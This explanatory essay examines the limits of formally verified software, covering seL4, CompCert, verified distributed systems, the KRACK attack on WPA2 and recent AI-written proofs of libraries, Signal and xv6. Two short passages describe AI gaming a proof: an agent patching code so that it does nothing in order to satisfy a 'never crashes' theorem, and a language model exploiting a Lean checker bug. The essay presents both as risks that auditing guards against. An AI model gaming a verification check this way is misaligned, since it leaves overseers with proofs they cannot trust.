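| Caches and address translation | The kernel manages the processor's stores of recent data and addresses correctly, and this has no effect on the kernel's behaviour. |
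| Boot code | About 1,200 lines bring the kernel into a valid starting state. |
| The kernel's own memory | Memory behaves normally while the kernel runs. The team proved conditions that should ensure this, but the proof assistant did not check that the list of conditions is complete. |
| Direct memory access | Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are absent or do not misbehave. |
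| Side channels | The hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow. Only confidentiality depends on this, and the Foundation acknowledges that it is false. |

The assumption about devices is hard for system builders to satisfy. A network card usually writes incoming data straight to memory, so a faulty driver could make it overwrite the kernel. Many computers have hardware that restricts where devices can write, but none of the verified configurations takes this hardware into account, so someone must also verify the driver for the proofs to carry over.

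The Foundation argues that a short list of assumptions is an advantage because people can focus on checking a few small pieces, but faults in those pieces can be as serious as any others. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (22 July 2026) disclosed a critical bug that had affected every earlier version on 32-bit Arm, including verified configurations. A program with enough authority could remove a piece of memory from use and then ask the kernel to tidy the cache for it. The kernel did not check whether the memory was still accessible, so the whole system crashed.

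The proof that no program can crash the kernel was still valid, but it relied on the false assumption that cache operations were harmless. The same release fixed a fault in how the kernel saves and restores one Arm register. The fault let one thread overwrite a value belonging to another, and it also affected verified configurations, because the proofs assume that switching between threads works.

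A later release, version 17.0.0, followed an audit of code outside the proofs. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the developers thank the AI company Anthropic for reporting some of the problems.

The Foundation reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009, but has found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code. That contrast is good evidence that the proof works, because the same developers wrote both kinds of code and the project runs hundreds of tests on every change. It is weaker evidence of how often a verified configuration fails, since the cache bug does not count as a defect in verified code.

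### Timing channels

The false assumption about side channels mainly concerns timing. A processor's cache holds copies of recently used data, which the processor can read much faster than data in main memory. When two programs share a cache, each pushes some of the other's data out. A program can therefore time its own reads to infer which memory another program has used, even without a capability for that memory.

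In January 2018 researchers disclosed two attacks, Meltdown and Spectre, that made such channels far more dangerous. Modern processors work ahead by guessing which instructions will come next. They cancel the results of wrong guesses, but traces remain in the cache. On many Intel processors, Meltdown let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory through these traces. Spectre causes the processor to guess wrongly while running another program, in a way that exposes that program's secrets. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 releases*, the developers added defences against both attacks on x86, the Intel and AMD architecture, in version 9.0.0. The attacks showed how much a processor can leak even when all its instructions give the right results, but they did not contradict the confidentiality theorem, which covers information stored in the kernel but not timing.

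The research group that created seL4 is working on a more general defence, *time protection*. The kernel gives each domain its own section of the large shared caches. Each time it switches domains, it clears the smaller stores that it can't divide, and it makes every switch take the same time so that the clearing time reveals nothing.

Proving that this works is difficult because a processor's official description covers the results of instructions but deliberately omits how long they take. The researchers therefore leave the exact times unknown and assume only that they depend on certain parts of the processor's state. If the kernel divides or resets all of those parts between domains, one domain can't influence another's timing. This requires hardware that lets the kernel do so, and many processors don't. Trustworthy Systems reports in *The seL4 verification project* that it has evaluated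 the mechanisms and is still formalising their correctness. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, June 2026) still discusses obstacles to the proof.

### Attacks on real vehicles

HACMS, a programme that the US military research agency DARPA began in 2012, tested seL4 against professional attackers. The test vehicles included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Attackers could easily take over the original systems. Engineers then rebuilt parts of the software. On the helicopter's mission computer, they used seL4 to separate critical functions from less trusted ones such as the camera software.

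In 2015 the attackers had access to one part of the helicopter's computer system and six weeks to take over the rest, but they failed. In February 2017 the helicopter was attacked in flight by rogue camera software and by a virus on a USB stick plugged in during maintenance. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the safe operation of the aircraft. At the 2021 DEF CON conference, DARPA invited hackers to "steal this drone", and Heiser reports that nobody compromised the seL4-based system.

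These results are consistent with the integrity theorem, under which an attacker can ruin a component but cannot act beyond that component's authority. However, they come from tests by particular attackers with limited time. The engineers had also redesigned the software around the kernel, so we cannot tell from a comparison with the original vehicles how much of the improvement came from seL4. A conventional kernel with the same division into components might also have resisted some of the attacks.

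### Which versions have which proofs

The proofs cover particular combinations of processor and settings. The table draws on the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, later announcements from Proofcraft, and Trustworthy Systems' account of the machine-code proofs. *MCS* is a version of the kernel for systems, such as cars, that mix critical and less critical tasks. It can limit how much processor time each task uses.

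| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arm, 32-bit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arm, 32-bit, with support for virtual machines | Yes | No | No | No |
| Arm, 64-bit | Yes | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | No |
| RISC-V, 64-bit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RISC-V, 64-bit, MCS | Yes, since June 2026 | No | No | No |
| Arm, MCS | In progress | No | No | No |
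| x86, 64-bit | Yes | No | No | No |

The proofs don't cover every board or configuration option. The seL4 Foundation lists all four proofs for one 32-bit Arm board, the Sabre Lite, but only functional correctness for another that supports floating-point arithmetic. On x86, the proof leaves out the *fast path*, an optimised route for common messages. None of the proofs covers a kernel running on several processor cores. Researchers are working on a design that runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core, and the Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules that project for completion in the third quarter of 2028.

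Configurations outside the table can have the kinds of bugs that the proofs exclude. Version 16.0.0 fixed one such bug in an unverified x86 configuration. The bug let a malicious virtual machine, together with the program managing it, run its own code inside the kernel. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Configurations* warns that even the build setting that blocks options incompatible with verification "does NOT imply you are using a verified kernel".

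A verified kernel is also only part of a system. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that building a system on a verified configuration does not automatically make the system verified or keep its components apart. If a developer gives the music player a capability for the brake controller's memory, the kernel will correctly let the player write to it. Developers can describe the intended capabilities in a formal language, and on the Sabre Lite a verified program then sets up the system to match it, but they still have to choose the right capabilities.

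Software that runs on seL4 needs its own proofs. The kernel has no file system, no networking and almost no device drivers, so a product that uses it may get them from an unverified copy of Linux in a virtual machine. The Chinese carmaker NIO has shipped seL4 in electric cars since 2024. The kernel's theorems can help show that a fault in one of a car's programs stays contained, but they do not cover whether the braking program works correctly.

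## How verified systems have failed

The cache bug that could crash seL4 was outside the part of the system that the proofs cover. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months searching systematically for such faults in three research prototypes that their developers had already proved correct.

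A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages over a network. IronFleet and Verdi each run copies of a service on several servers and make them behave like a single reliable one. Chapar stores data on several servers and is designed to provide *causal consistency*, which means, for instance, that anyone who can see a reply can also see the message it answers. The servers coordinate through a *protocol*, a set of rules for exchanging messages. Protocols are hard to implement because they have to work even when a server crashes in the middle of an exchange.

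The team read the code, specifications and documentation, listed each system's assumptions, and tried to violate them. One tool ran the servers while duplicating and reordering network packets, cutting disk writes short and returning errors from the operating system. The team also checked whether bugs from one system, or from unverified systems, occurred in the others. In all, the team found 16 bugs.

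| Location | Bugs | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protocol logic | 0 | None |
| Unverified interface code | 11 | Servers crashed, hung, lost data or gave wrong answers |
| Specification | 2 | A faulty program could pass verification |
| Verification tools | 3 | Two could make a faulty program appear verified, and one stopped the prover from running |

The interface code, or *shim layer*, connects the proved part of a system to the network, the disk and the operating system. The parts where the team found bugs were typically only a few hundred lines long.

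### Where proved code meets the rest

Many of the interface bugs came from false assumptions about the environment. Verdi's developers assumed that a single read from a network connection returns a client's whole request. A read may return only the first part, and the server crashed when it tried to decode the fragment. Verdi saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events, but it erased the old snapshot before it had safely written the new one. A crash between the two steps lost the data.

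Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers sent updates by UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. In a test, client A stored the value "NA" and then replaced it with "Request". Client B read "Request" and stored "Reply". The network then delivered A's first update again, and a server applied it a second time. Client C could then see "Reply" but found "NA" instead of "Request", which violates causal consistency. Chapar's developers answered, correctly, that consistency is guaranteed if the communication properties in their model hold, but UDP does not provide those properties.

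One of the 11 bugs occurred in code that a tool had generated from Verdi's verified source. When a server has been offline, another server calls a function that lists the entries the first one missed. The function calls itself once for each entry, so with more than 500,000 entries it ran out of stack memory and crashed. The proof did not cover how much stack memory the function used.

Nine of the 11 bugs made servers crash or hang. Many of these failures did not violate the safety properties that Verdi's and Chapar's developers had proved, because a crashed server never gives a wrong answer. Neither system's developers had tried to prove liveness. The researchers found no interface bugs in IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components.

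CompCert, a verified C compiler, had a similar pattern of faults. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. For example, one version of GCC compiled a comparison so that 1 came out greater than 255.

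In CompCert, Yang and colleagues found six mistranslations in the front end, which reads the source program and which the proof did not cover. One involved the expression

−1 <= (1 && x)

The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true for every x and the result should be 1. CompCert's code returned 0 because the front end did not treat the comparison as signed.

### What the proved parts withstood

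Partly in response to these reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to some of the front end. Yang and colleagues then used Csmith to test the version under development in early 2011 for about six years of processor time, and found no program that it mistranslated. They found bugs in every other compiler's "middle end", the stage that rearranges a program to make it faster, but none in CompCert's. Csmith did not generate programs with floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, but the contrast with the other compilers is still strong evidence that the proof prevented real bugs.

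Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified distributed systems, which is also impressive. In a year of sampled bug reports for four unverified systems, they found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the counts directly, because the unverified systems are larger, have many more features and users, and were built by bigger teams. They explain the difference by arguing that a fault in verified code survives only if a matching error in the specification or the tools hides it.

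A proof of the protocol would cover few of the bugs in the same sample. Of the 555 bugs, 12 (about 2%) were in the protocol, 230 were in the code that stores data on each computer, and 160 were in management tools.

### Specifications and tools that let faults through

IronFleet's specification was too weak. When a client gets no reply, it sends its request again, so a server may receive "add 1" twice. IronFleet's server recognised the repeat and added 1 only once, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of code to turn off duplicate detection, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers said they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness for such systems did not include executing each request exactly once. They documented this in a code comment.

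The other specification bug was a vacuous check in a Chapar example. A program uploads a photo and then posts the word "Uploaded". Anyone who sees the post should also be able to see the photo. The check ran only when the post said "Uploaded", and it tested that the post was not empty instead of testing the photo, so it could never fail.

The worst tool bug was in NuBuild, the program that ran IronFleet's verifier on each file and read its output. If the solver Z3 crashed, the verifier first printed its usual summary, which could show no errors, and then a line about the crash. NuBuild stopped reading after the summary, so after such a crash it accepted any program, even one that asserted "false". The IronFleet download triggered this failure because it combined a 64-bit copy of Z3 with 32-bit libraries. In another bug, interrupting the verifier produced a message that it had found no errors.

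Fonseca and colleagues found no faults in the parts of the tools that do the logical reasoning, but such parts can fail too. The Lean bug of July 2026, which let a malicious program prove "False", was in the kernel, the core of the checker. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) reports that when people discuss new Lean proofs, they now consider whether a language model exploited such a bug. Keles also guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand. When verification was rare and slow, peer reviewers and other researchers examined what a project had proved, and its authors' reputations depended on it. That scrutiny is hard to keep up at the new volume.

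### Behaviour that the model left out

The WPA2 standard protects Wi-Fi networks. When a laptop or phone (the *client*) joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. In 2005 researchers proved that this *four-way handshake* keeps the key secret and confirms both parties' identities. Others proved that the encryption used for later data is secure as long as no *nonce* repeats under the same key. A nonce is a number meant to be used once, and WPA2 takes it from a packet counter that resets whenever the client installs a key.

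The condition about nonces is essential. The encryption combines each packet p with a stream of bits k(n), which depends on the key and the nonce n:

c = p ⊕ k(n)

The symbol ⊕ means that each bit of the result is 1 if the two input bits differ and 0 if they match. If two packets use the same nonce, the stream cancels out:

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = p₁ ⊕ p₂

An attacker who knows or can guess one packet can then read the other.

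In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack that forces nonces to repeat. The client receives message 3, answers with message 4 and installs the key. The attacker blocks message 4, so the access point sends message 3 again. The client then installs the same key again, which resets the counter, and its next packets reuse earlier nonces.

Vanhoef's *Key Reinstallation Attacks* points out that the attack does not contradict either proof. The key stays secret, and the attacker can't impersonate anyone in the handshake. But the model of the handshake did not describe when a client installs the key, so nobody could have used it to prove that nonces never repeat, which the second proof assumed. According to *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), people had examined the handshake and the encryption separately, but apparently nobody had looked closely at how they worked together.

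Clients that followed the standard were more vulnerable, because its description of the client's behaviour explicitly allowed for repeated copies of message 3. Windows and iOS violated the standard by ignoring the copies, so this attack failed on them, although a variant against another handshake still worked. Windows would have had to accept the copies to be proved compliant with the standard. On Android 6 and many Linux systems, a repeated message 3 made the client install an all-zero key, apparently because the standard suggests erasing the key from memory after it is first installed.

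Formal analysis also helped to secure WPA2. Galois' *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* recounts that such analysis exposed a problem in an early version, which led to an improved standard. After KRACK, researchers built a larger model that included nonce reuse. This model reproduced the attacks, and the researchers used it to prove that certain countermeasures work.

Models of processors can have similar omissions. CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor omitted the limit on the size of a number in one type of instruction. The compiler therefore produced an instruction containing −44,432, although the 16-bit field for that number can't hold anything below −32,768. The assembler, a separate tool, rejected the instruction before it could do harm.

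seL4's confidentiality proof had a more serious omission. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, recall that the team warned in writing that its proof could miss a channel through processor state that the kernel never reads. Within a month, Anna Lyons found one on the very processor the team had used for the proof. The kernel failed to clear a record of which memory a program had reserved for exclusive access, so one program could in principle use it to signal to another. The team later used a detailed model of the processor to search for other state of this kind.

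### Fetzer's argument

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that complete reliability through proof was "not even a theoretical possibility". The article, *Program verification*, set off a furious dispute among computer scientists. Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, a 1989 essay on the controversy, reports a summary of the argument by three critics:

1. The purpose of program verification is to guarantee a program's performance by mathematical means.
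2. This is possible for algorithms, which no machine can execute, but not for programs, which a machine can execute.
3. Trying to guarantee the reliability of programs is therefore fruitless, with little to gain and much to lose.

Fetzer accepted the summary, as long as the first premise was read as the view of verification's supporters. The second premise depends on the difference between knowledge from proof and knowledge from observation. An algorithm is abstract, so a proof can establish its properties with certainty. But a running program is part of a physical machine, and people can learn how a physical machine behaves only by observing it, which never gives certainty.

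Many supporters rejected the first premise, saying they aimed to make accurate predictions about computers, as a physical science does, rather than to achieve mathematical certainty. But some well-known statements had sounded more ambitious. C. A. R. Hoare, one of the field's founders, had written that all the consequences of executing a program "in any given environment" could in principle be deduced from its text. Barwise observed that "environment" could mean either the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them. Hoare's statement is false if it refers to the physical surroundings, but it can be true if it refers to the model, in which case it is only as useful as the model is accurate.

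Barwise accepted that a theorem about a program is a theorem about a model, but denied that the third claim follows. All applied mathematics is about models, including the calculations used to predict the orbits of planets. Computers are easier to model than most things because people built them and understand how they work. Barwise was more worried about modeling a program's surroundings, since that model may have to include what users believe and want.

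Fetzer (1990) later took a narrower position in *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views*, arguing that proofs give only "relative, inconclusive evidence" about performance and should be one method among several, with more testing where lives are at stake. Charlie Martin, who had been arguing with Fetzer online, replied that he could find almost nothing to disagree with. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, thinks the original argument works only against someone who claims verification makes testing unnecessary. Paulson also illustrates the limits of testing by comparing a program to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

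The seL4 Foundation's point about short lists of assumptions is also a reply to Fetzer, because a proof narrows what people have to doubt. Murray and van Oorschot quote Gerwin Klein, a leader of the seL4 project, saying in 2009 that the proof takes "7,500 lines of C code out of the equation".

Fetzer's second premise is true, as *row-hammer* attacks show. In these attacks, a program changes bits in memory that it never writes to, by repeatedly accessing nearby cells. Formal models usually assume that a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. But most of the failures above had nothing to do with the physical nature of computers. The duplicated packets, the reinstalled key and the misread crash report all involved one piece of software not doing what another required, and a wider proof could have covered them. Fonseca and colleagues did not look for hardware faults, so their results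 can't show how rare those are. The evidence counts most strongly against the third claim. Other projects keep finding bugs in the kinds of code that make up CompCert's optimiser and the distributed protocols, and proof appears to have removed such bugs from the verified versions.

The "narrowing" reply fits the distributed systems well. The bugs were concentrated in a small amount of code, and a toolkit that Fonseca and colleagues built to test only those areas detected 13 of the 16. It fits KRACK poorly, because nobody had listed an assumption about when a client installs its key. Anything a model leaves out is in effect an assumption that it doesn't matter, and such assumptions are hard to list. Even explicit assumptions take work to understand. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, told Murray and van Oorschot that it took about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well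 enough to prepare two lectures on it.

### When assumptions restrict the system

A proof's assumptions can also restrict how people use a system. Murray and van Oorschot call the ban on device interrupts in seL4's confidentiality proof a severe restriction for many users. Some of those users may only need to keep programs out of one another's memory and may not care about leaks through interrupts, but the theorem gives them no assurance if they turn interrupts on. A version for memory alone might reuse much of the existing proof, but as of 2018 nobody had produced one, and the work required was unclear. Murray and van Oorschot write that, in general, little is known about how much a proof is still worth when one of its assumptions fails.

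Developers may also change a system to make it easier to verify, but the change may not make it safer. Murray and van Oorschot suggest comparing the changes that a proof needs with the changes that stop real attacks. Changes that only the proof needs take effort without improving security, and some may do harm. For instance, the scheduler that seL4's developers added for the confidentiality proof might introduce new timing channels.

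WireGuard is a protocol for private connections over the internet that needs only one round trip to set up a key. In their 2018 proof, Dowling and Paterson added an extra message to the protocol so that they could analyse its key exchange separately from its data transfer. The extra message removes the advantage of a single round trip, and Murray and van Oorschot point out that the proof doesn't show whether it stops a real attack or only makes the analysis easier. The proof gives users of the original protocol no direct guarantee, and no implementation of the modified protocol existed.

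Proofs can also make later repairs harder. One crash involved servers that had fallen behind, and Verdi's developers fixed it by enlarging a buffer in the unverified code. The crash in the verified function was harder to fix, according to Fonseca and colleagues, because a repair would require reasoning about memory use within the proof framework.

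## What AI-written proofs of real software cover

Until recently, people wrote nearly all proofs about software by hand, so repairing verified code was laborious and seL4's proof took about 20 person-years. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected language models to reduce this labor. A model's mistakes in a proof do little harm, because the proof checker rejects the proof and the model tries again. Kleppmann also saw a growing need for proofs, since people would otherwise have to review the code that AI writes.

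Between September and November 2026, three teams published AI-written proofs for 123 open-source libraries, a small operating system and the encryption code of the messaging app Signal.

### From a fuzz test to a theorem

The project on libraries started from existing tests. Programmers often test a library by *fuzzing*, running it on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. A library can't run by itself, so they write a *harness*, a small program that calls the library's functions on each input. For a library that reads images, the harness might call the functions that decode the input and then release the memory. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such harnesses continuously for open-source projects.

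In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the verification company Theorem turned these tests into theorems, an effort described in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the system, OSS-Verify, works:

1. A compiler turns the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, a processor design with fairly simple instructions. For C and C++ code, it also inserts checks that stop the program if it uses memory it shouldn't.
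2. A tool combines the compiled program with formal models of the processor and of a Linux process. From these it generates the theorem that the test always passes. Nobody writes any part of the theorem by hand.
3. Anthropic's model Claude writes a proof in the proof assistant Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The tool generates a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude proves that instead.

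If P is the compiled program, x an input and e everything the operating system might do, including where it places things in memory, the theorem has the form

for all x and e, if x is smaller than 64 MB, then P exits normally

The theorem is stronger than it looks because the inserted checks make reading past the end of a buffer count as a crash. In an ordinary program, such a read may go unnoticed. The checks can still miss a stray access that jumps past the end of one object and lands inside another. A program that ran forever would also violate the theorem, because it would never exit.

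Claude found hundreds of bugs during the work. Lim and colleagues note that some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) mentions a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

Claude proved theorems for 239 entry points, the functions through which harnesses receive their input. OpenNET puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, with some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). It was not efficient enough to be routine, and Lim and colleagues list the number of tokens, or amount of text, the model has to process among the things that still need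 to come down.

### What "never crashes" leaves out

The easiest way to stop a program from crashing is to make it do nothing. An image decoder that rejects every file would satisfy the theorem, so an agent allowed to patch the code could cheat this way. OSS-Verify penalises patches, logs them for auditing, and gives Claude extra credit for proving which inputs each patch affects. If Claude proves that a patch affects only files with an impossible width, an auditor can see that ordinary images still decode as before. For some libraries, Claude proved the theorem without changing any code, which avoids the problem. Anthropic is publishing proofs of this kind, so outsiders can check them against the original library.

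A library can also give wrong answers without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules of how software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A "never crashes" theorem also misses these bugs unless the harness contains further checks.

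Some harnesses check for more than crashes. One common test compresses the input, decompresses the result and fails if it differs from the original. A proof that this test always passes covers the correctness of the round trip as well as crashes, but a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would also pass. OpenNET reports that Claude proved the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, correct against RFC 1950. That theorem needed a specification from outside the code, which RFC 1950 provided as the published standard for zlib's data format.

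The theorems also depend on the model of the machine. According to EconoTimes, the model covers a single-threaded program running on RISC-V, with a fixed memory budget and all its library code built in. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors and load a different standard library, glibc, when the program starts. Many memory bugs come from the source code and would appear on any processor, so the proofs are still good evidence about the versions people use. But they do not rule out errors that a compiler introduces only on x86, or bugs that occur only with more than one thread.

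Extending the model to x86 takes considerable work. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports that the function that checks whether two pieces of text are equal has 14 instructions in the RISC-V version and 316 in the version glibc selected for the team's x86 processor. The team proved how a complete x86 program behaves from start to finish, but only for a processor matching the one in its test machine. The theorem also allows the program to crash in glibc's start-up code, before the program's own code begins.

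### Reading twice from the same file

Even with a perfect machine model and a library that only has to avoid crashing, the theorem covers only the calls that the harness makes. Lim and colleagues, who have worked on fuzzing for a decade, demonstrate the problem with a small library written for the purpose. It has three functions that open a stream of data, read from it and close it. The library keeps two numbers for each open stream: *cap*, its length in bytes, and *pos*, the position the reader has reached. When a program asks for *len* bytes, the library copies

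min(len, cap)

bytes, starting at *pos*. It should copy at most the bytes that remain:

min(len, cap − pos)

The harness opens a stream, requests 64 bytes once and closes it. Since *pos* is 0 at the first read, the two formulas give the same number, and the read stays within the stream, however long the stream is. OSS-Verify can therefore prove that the harness does not crash on any input up to 64 MB.

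Now suppose that a program reads a 64-byte stream in two pieces of 40 bytes. The stream's bytes have the numbers 0 to 63.

| Call | pos before the call | Bytes the library copies | Bytes past the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First read of 40 bytes | 0 | 0 to 39 | 0 |
| Second read of 40 bytes | 40 | 40 to 79 | 16 |

On the second call, the library compares the requested 40 bytes with the full length of 64, not the 24 bytes that remain, so it does not shorten the read. It also copies the next 16 bytes in memory, which could include another user's data. The program is using the function correctly, because reading a stream in pieces is normal.

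The example is artificial, and Lim and colleagues don't show that any verified library contains this bug. To estimate how much real harnesses leave out, they checked which functions each harness calls for 29 of the 32 libraries with published proofs. On average, a harness called 22.1% of the functions its library offers to other programs. For cJSON, which reads a common data format, the figure was 6.5%.

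These percentages probably understate how much code the proofs cover, because they count only functions that the harness calls by name, and one call to a parser can run many others inside the library. They also don't reveal the fault in the example. That harness calls all three functions, so its coverage is 100%, but the fault depends on the order of the calls and the values passed to them.

### A harness for every legal use

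Calling the functions in random order would cover more cases, but many of the resulting crashes would be the caller's fault. For example, a program that reads from a closed stream breaks the library's rules, and no one could prove that it won't crash. Lim and colleagues use the term *verification harness* for a harness that includes every legal use and excludes every illegal one, which a useful harness has to do.

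To build one, AI agents first extract the rules from the library's code and documentation. Rules about the order of calls become formulas in temporal logic. "Read only while a stream is open", for example, becomes

(¬read W open) ∧ □(close → ○(¬read W open))

The circle ○ means "at the next step", and ¬read W open means that no read occurs before an open, whether or not an open ever comes. The formula therefore forbids reads before the first open, and after any close until the next open. The agents enforce rules about values, such as "never ask for more bytes than your buffer can hold", directly in the harness.

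The finished harness treats its input as a list of instructions. Each pair of bytes selects an operation (open, read or close) and a number to go with it. The harness skips a read if no stream is open, and closes the current stream before it opens another. Some input now corresponds to "open a 64-byte stream, read 40 bytes, read 40 bytes", so "never crashes" is false for this harness and cannot be proved.

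Lim and colleagues say that a proof about such a harness would cover every well-behaved program that uses the library. Their example doesn't quite achieve this. It computes the length of each read as a remainder after division by 64, so the length is at most 63. That excludes a read of 64 bytes, which would fill the buffer and was the only call the original harness made. The new harness also stores a stream's length in a single byte, which limits streams to 255 bytes. It never has two streams open at once, although Lim and colleagues elsewhere treat that as legal. The proof would miss a bug that needed any of these excluded cases. The example is only an illustration, but it shows how easily even people writing about omissions can leave something out of a short specification.

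Across the 29 libraries, the new harnesses call 89.3% of the functions on average. Lim and colleagues reviewed the harnesses by hand and found that light inspection was enough. They left out two large encryption libraries, OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, because each has more than 2,000 functions and a harness of that size would be too big to review properly. When they fuzzed the libraries with the new harnesses, they found new bugs, which are better evidence that the old harnesses were missing something than the percentages are.

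The new theorems are much harder to prove. In the old harness every run makes the same few calls, starting from a fresh state, so a proof can follow them one by one. The new harness allows any number of calls, and each starts from the state that the previous ones left behind. A proof needs an invariant that every legal call preserves. For the example it is

pos ≤ cap

With the correct formula, a read moves *pos* to pos + min(len, cap − pos), which is never more than *cap*. The faulty formula breaks the invariant because the second read moves *pos* from 40 to 80 in a stream of length 64.

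In a real library the invariant must also describe which memory is in use, which part of the program may release it, and how the library's internal data structures fit together. The prover has to express all this at the level of machine code, where the original program's structure is hard to see. Lim and colleagues have not proved their harnesses, which they published as a challenge for others.

### Signal's encryption

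A messaging program that sent everything unencrypted could still satisfy a "never crashes" theorem. For Signal, Google DeepMind therefore needed theorems about security. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, announced that a system of AI agents called AlphaProof Code had verified the app's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. The agents wrote more than three million lines of proof in Lean. (Press reports give figures above six million.)

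Many earlier security proofs covered only a protocol on paper. A sound protocol can still leak secrets if the code that implements it reuses a number that should be new each time. A proof about the compiled program can rule out such mistakes if the specification describes the protection they would break.

Proofs about this kind of encryption also depend on mathematical assumptions. To agree on a key in Signal, one phone picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ, and the other picks a secret number b and sends gᵇ. Both can then compute gᵃᵇ. An eavesdropper sees gᵃ and gᵇ, so the method is secure only if computing gᵃᵇ from them is too hard in practice. A security proof typically shows that anyone who could break the protocol could also solve a problem of this sort. If somebody found a fast way to solve that problem, the proof would still be valid, but it would no longer show that messages are secure.

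Human experts decided what the agents should prove. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that the process took four weeks, that Signal's staff gave feedback on the method, and that people had to review only about 1% of the code base. If that 1% refers to the Lean files, it is still at least 30,000 lines, about six times the length of seL4's abstract specification.

DeepMind also tested whether the specification would detect real faults. In an isolated copy of the code, the team restored two bugs that Signal had already fixed. For each bug, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. A vacuous specification would have failed this test, because every program satisfies it. But the test used only two known faults, so it gives less assurance about faults that nobody has thought of.

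The proofs have limits similar to those of the library proofs. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that they cover a harness program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of libsignal, the library it comes from. They don't cover group chats, for example, or anything that happens to a message once it is on the screen of an unlocked phone. Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs* (2026) adds that the guarantees extend only to the properties DeepMind's team specified, and that the team has published the proof files, so others can examine the choice of properties.

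### An operating system and a faulty processor model

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) applied formal verification to xv6, a complete operating-system kernel built for teaching. xv6 has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code and was not designed with verification in mind. They used Claude to write most of the proof, which has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. The project took 102 days, including the time to develop the underlying method.

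The main theorem guarantees that when a user types `echo hello world`, the only response they can see is "hello world" or one of a list of permitted errors, such as running out of memory. It also covers several other commands, combinations of them, and files that have to survive a power cut. It doesn't guarantee what appears on the screen if the user does something destructive, such as overwriting the program that reads commands, but the kernel's own data stays intact even then.

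For even this modest statement about `echo` to hold, the kernel has to correctly start up, load programs, share eight processor cores among them, handle interrupts, and recover its files after a power failure at any moment. The proof starts from the bytes of the compiled kernel, so it doesn't assume the compiler is correct. It also covers the boot code and devices that write directly to memory, whereas seL4's proofs rely on assumptions about both.

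In other respects the proof covers less than the seL4 proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not prove that one program's secrets stay hidden from another. They also did not prove liveness, so a machine that never displayed anything would satisfy the theorem. They ran the system in a simulator to confirm that it does respond. The proof also assumes a particular rule for when one core sees another's writes to memory, but the RISC-V standard permits processors with weaker rules.

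The work found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would crash the kernel. It also found a bug in the formal model of the RISC-V processor, from the organisation that maintains the RISC-V standard, and another in the tool that translates that model into Lean. The model is part of the trusted base, so other proofs might have relied on it being correct.

If a model wrongly makes the processor do something harmful, the proof gets stuck and somebody investigates. But if the model leaves out something harmful that the real processor does, the proof becomes easier and the error can go unnoticed.

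### Has the bottleneck moved?

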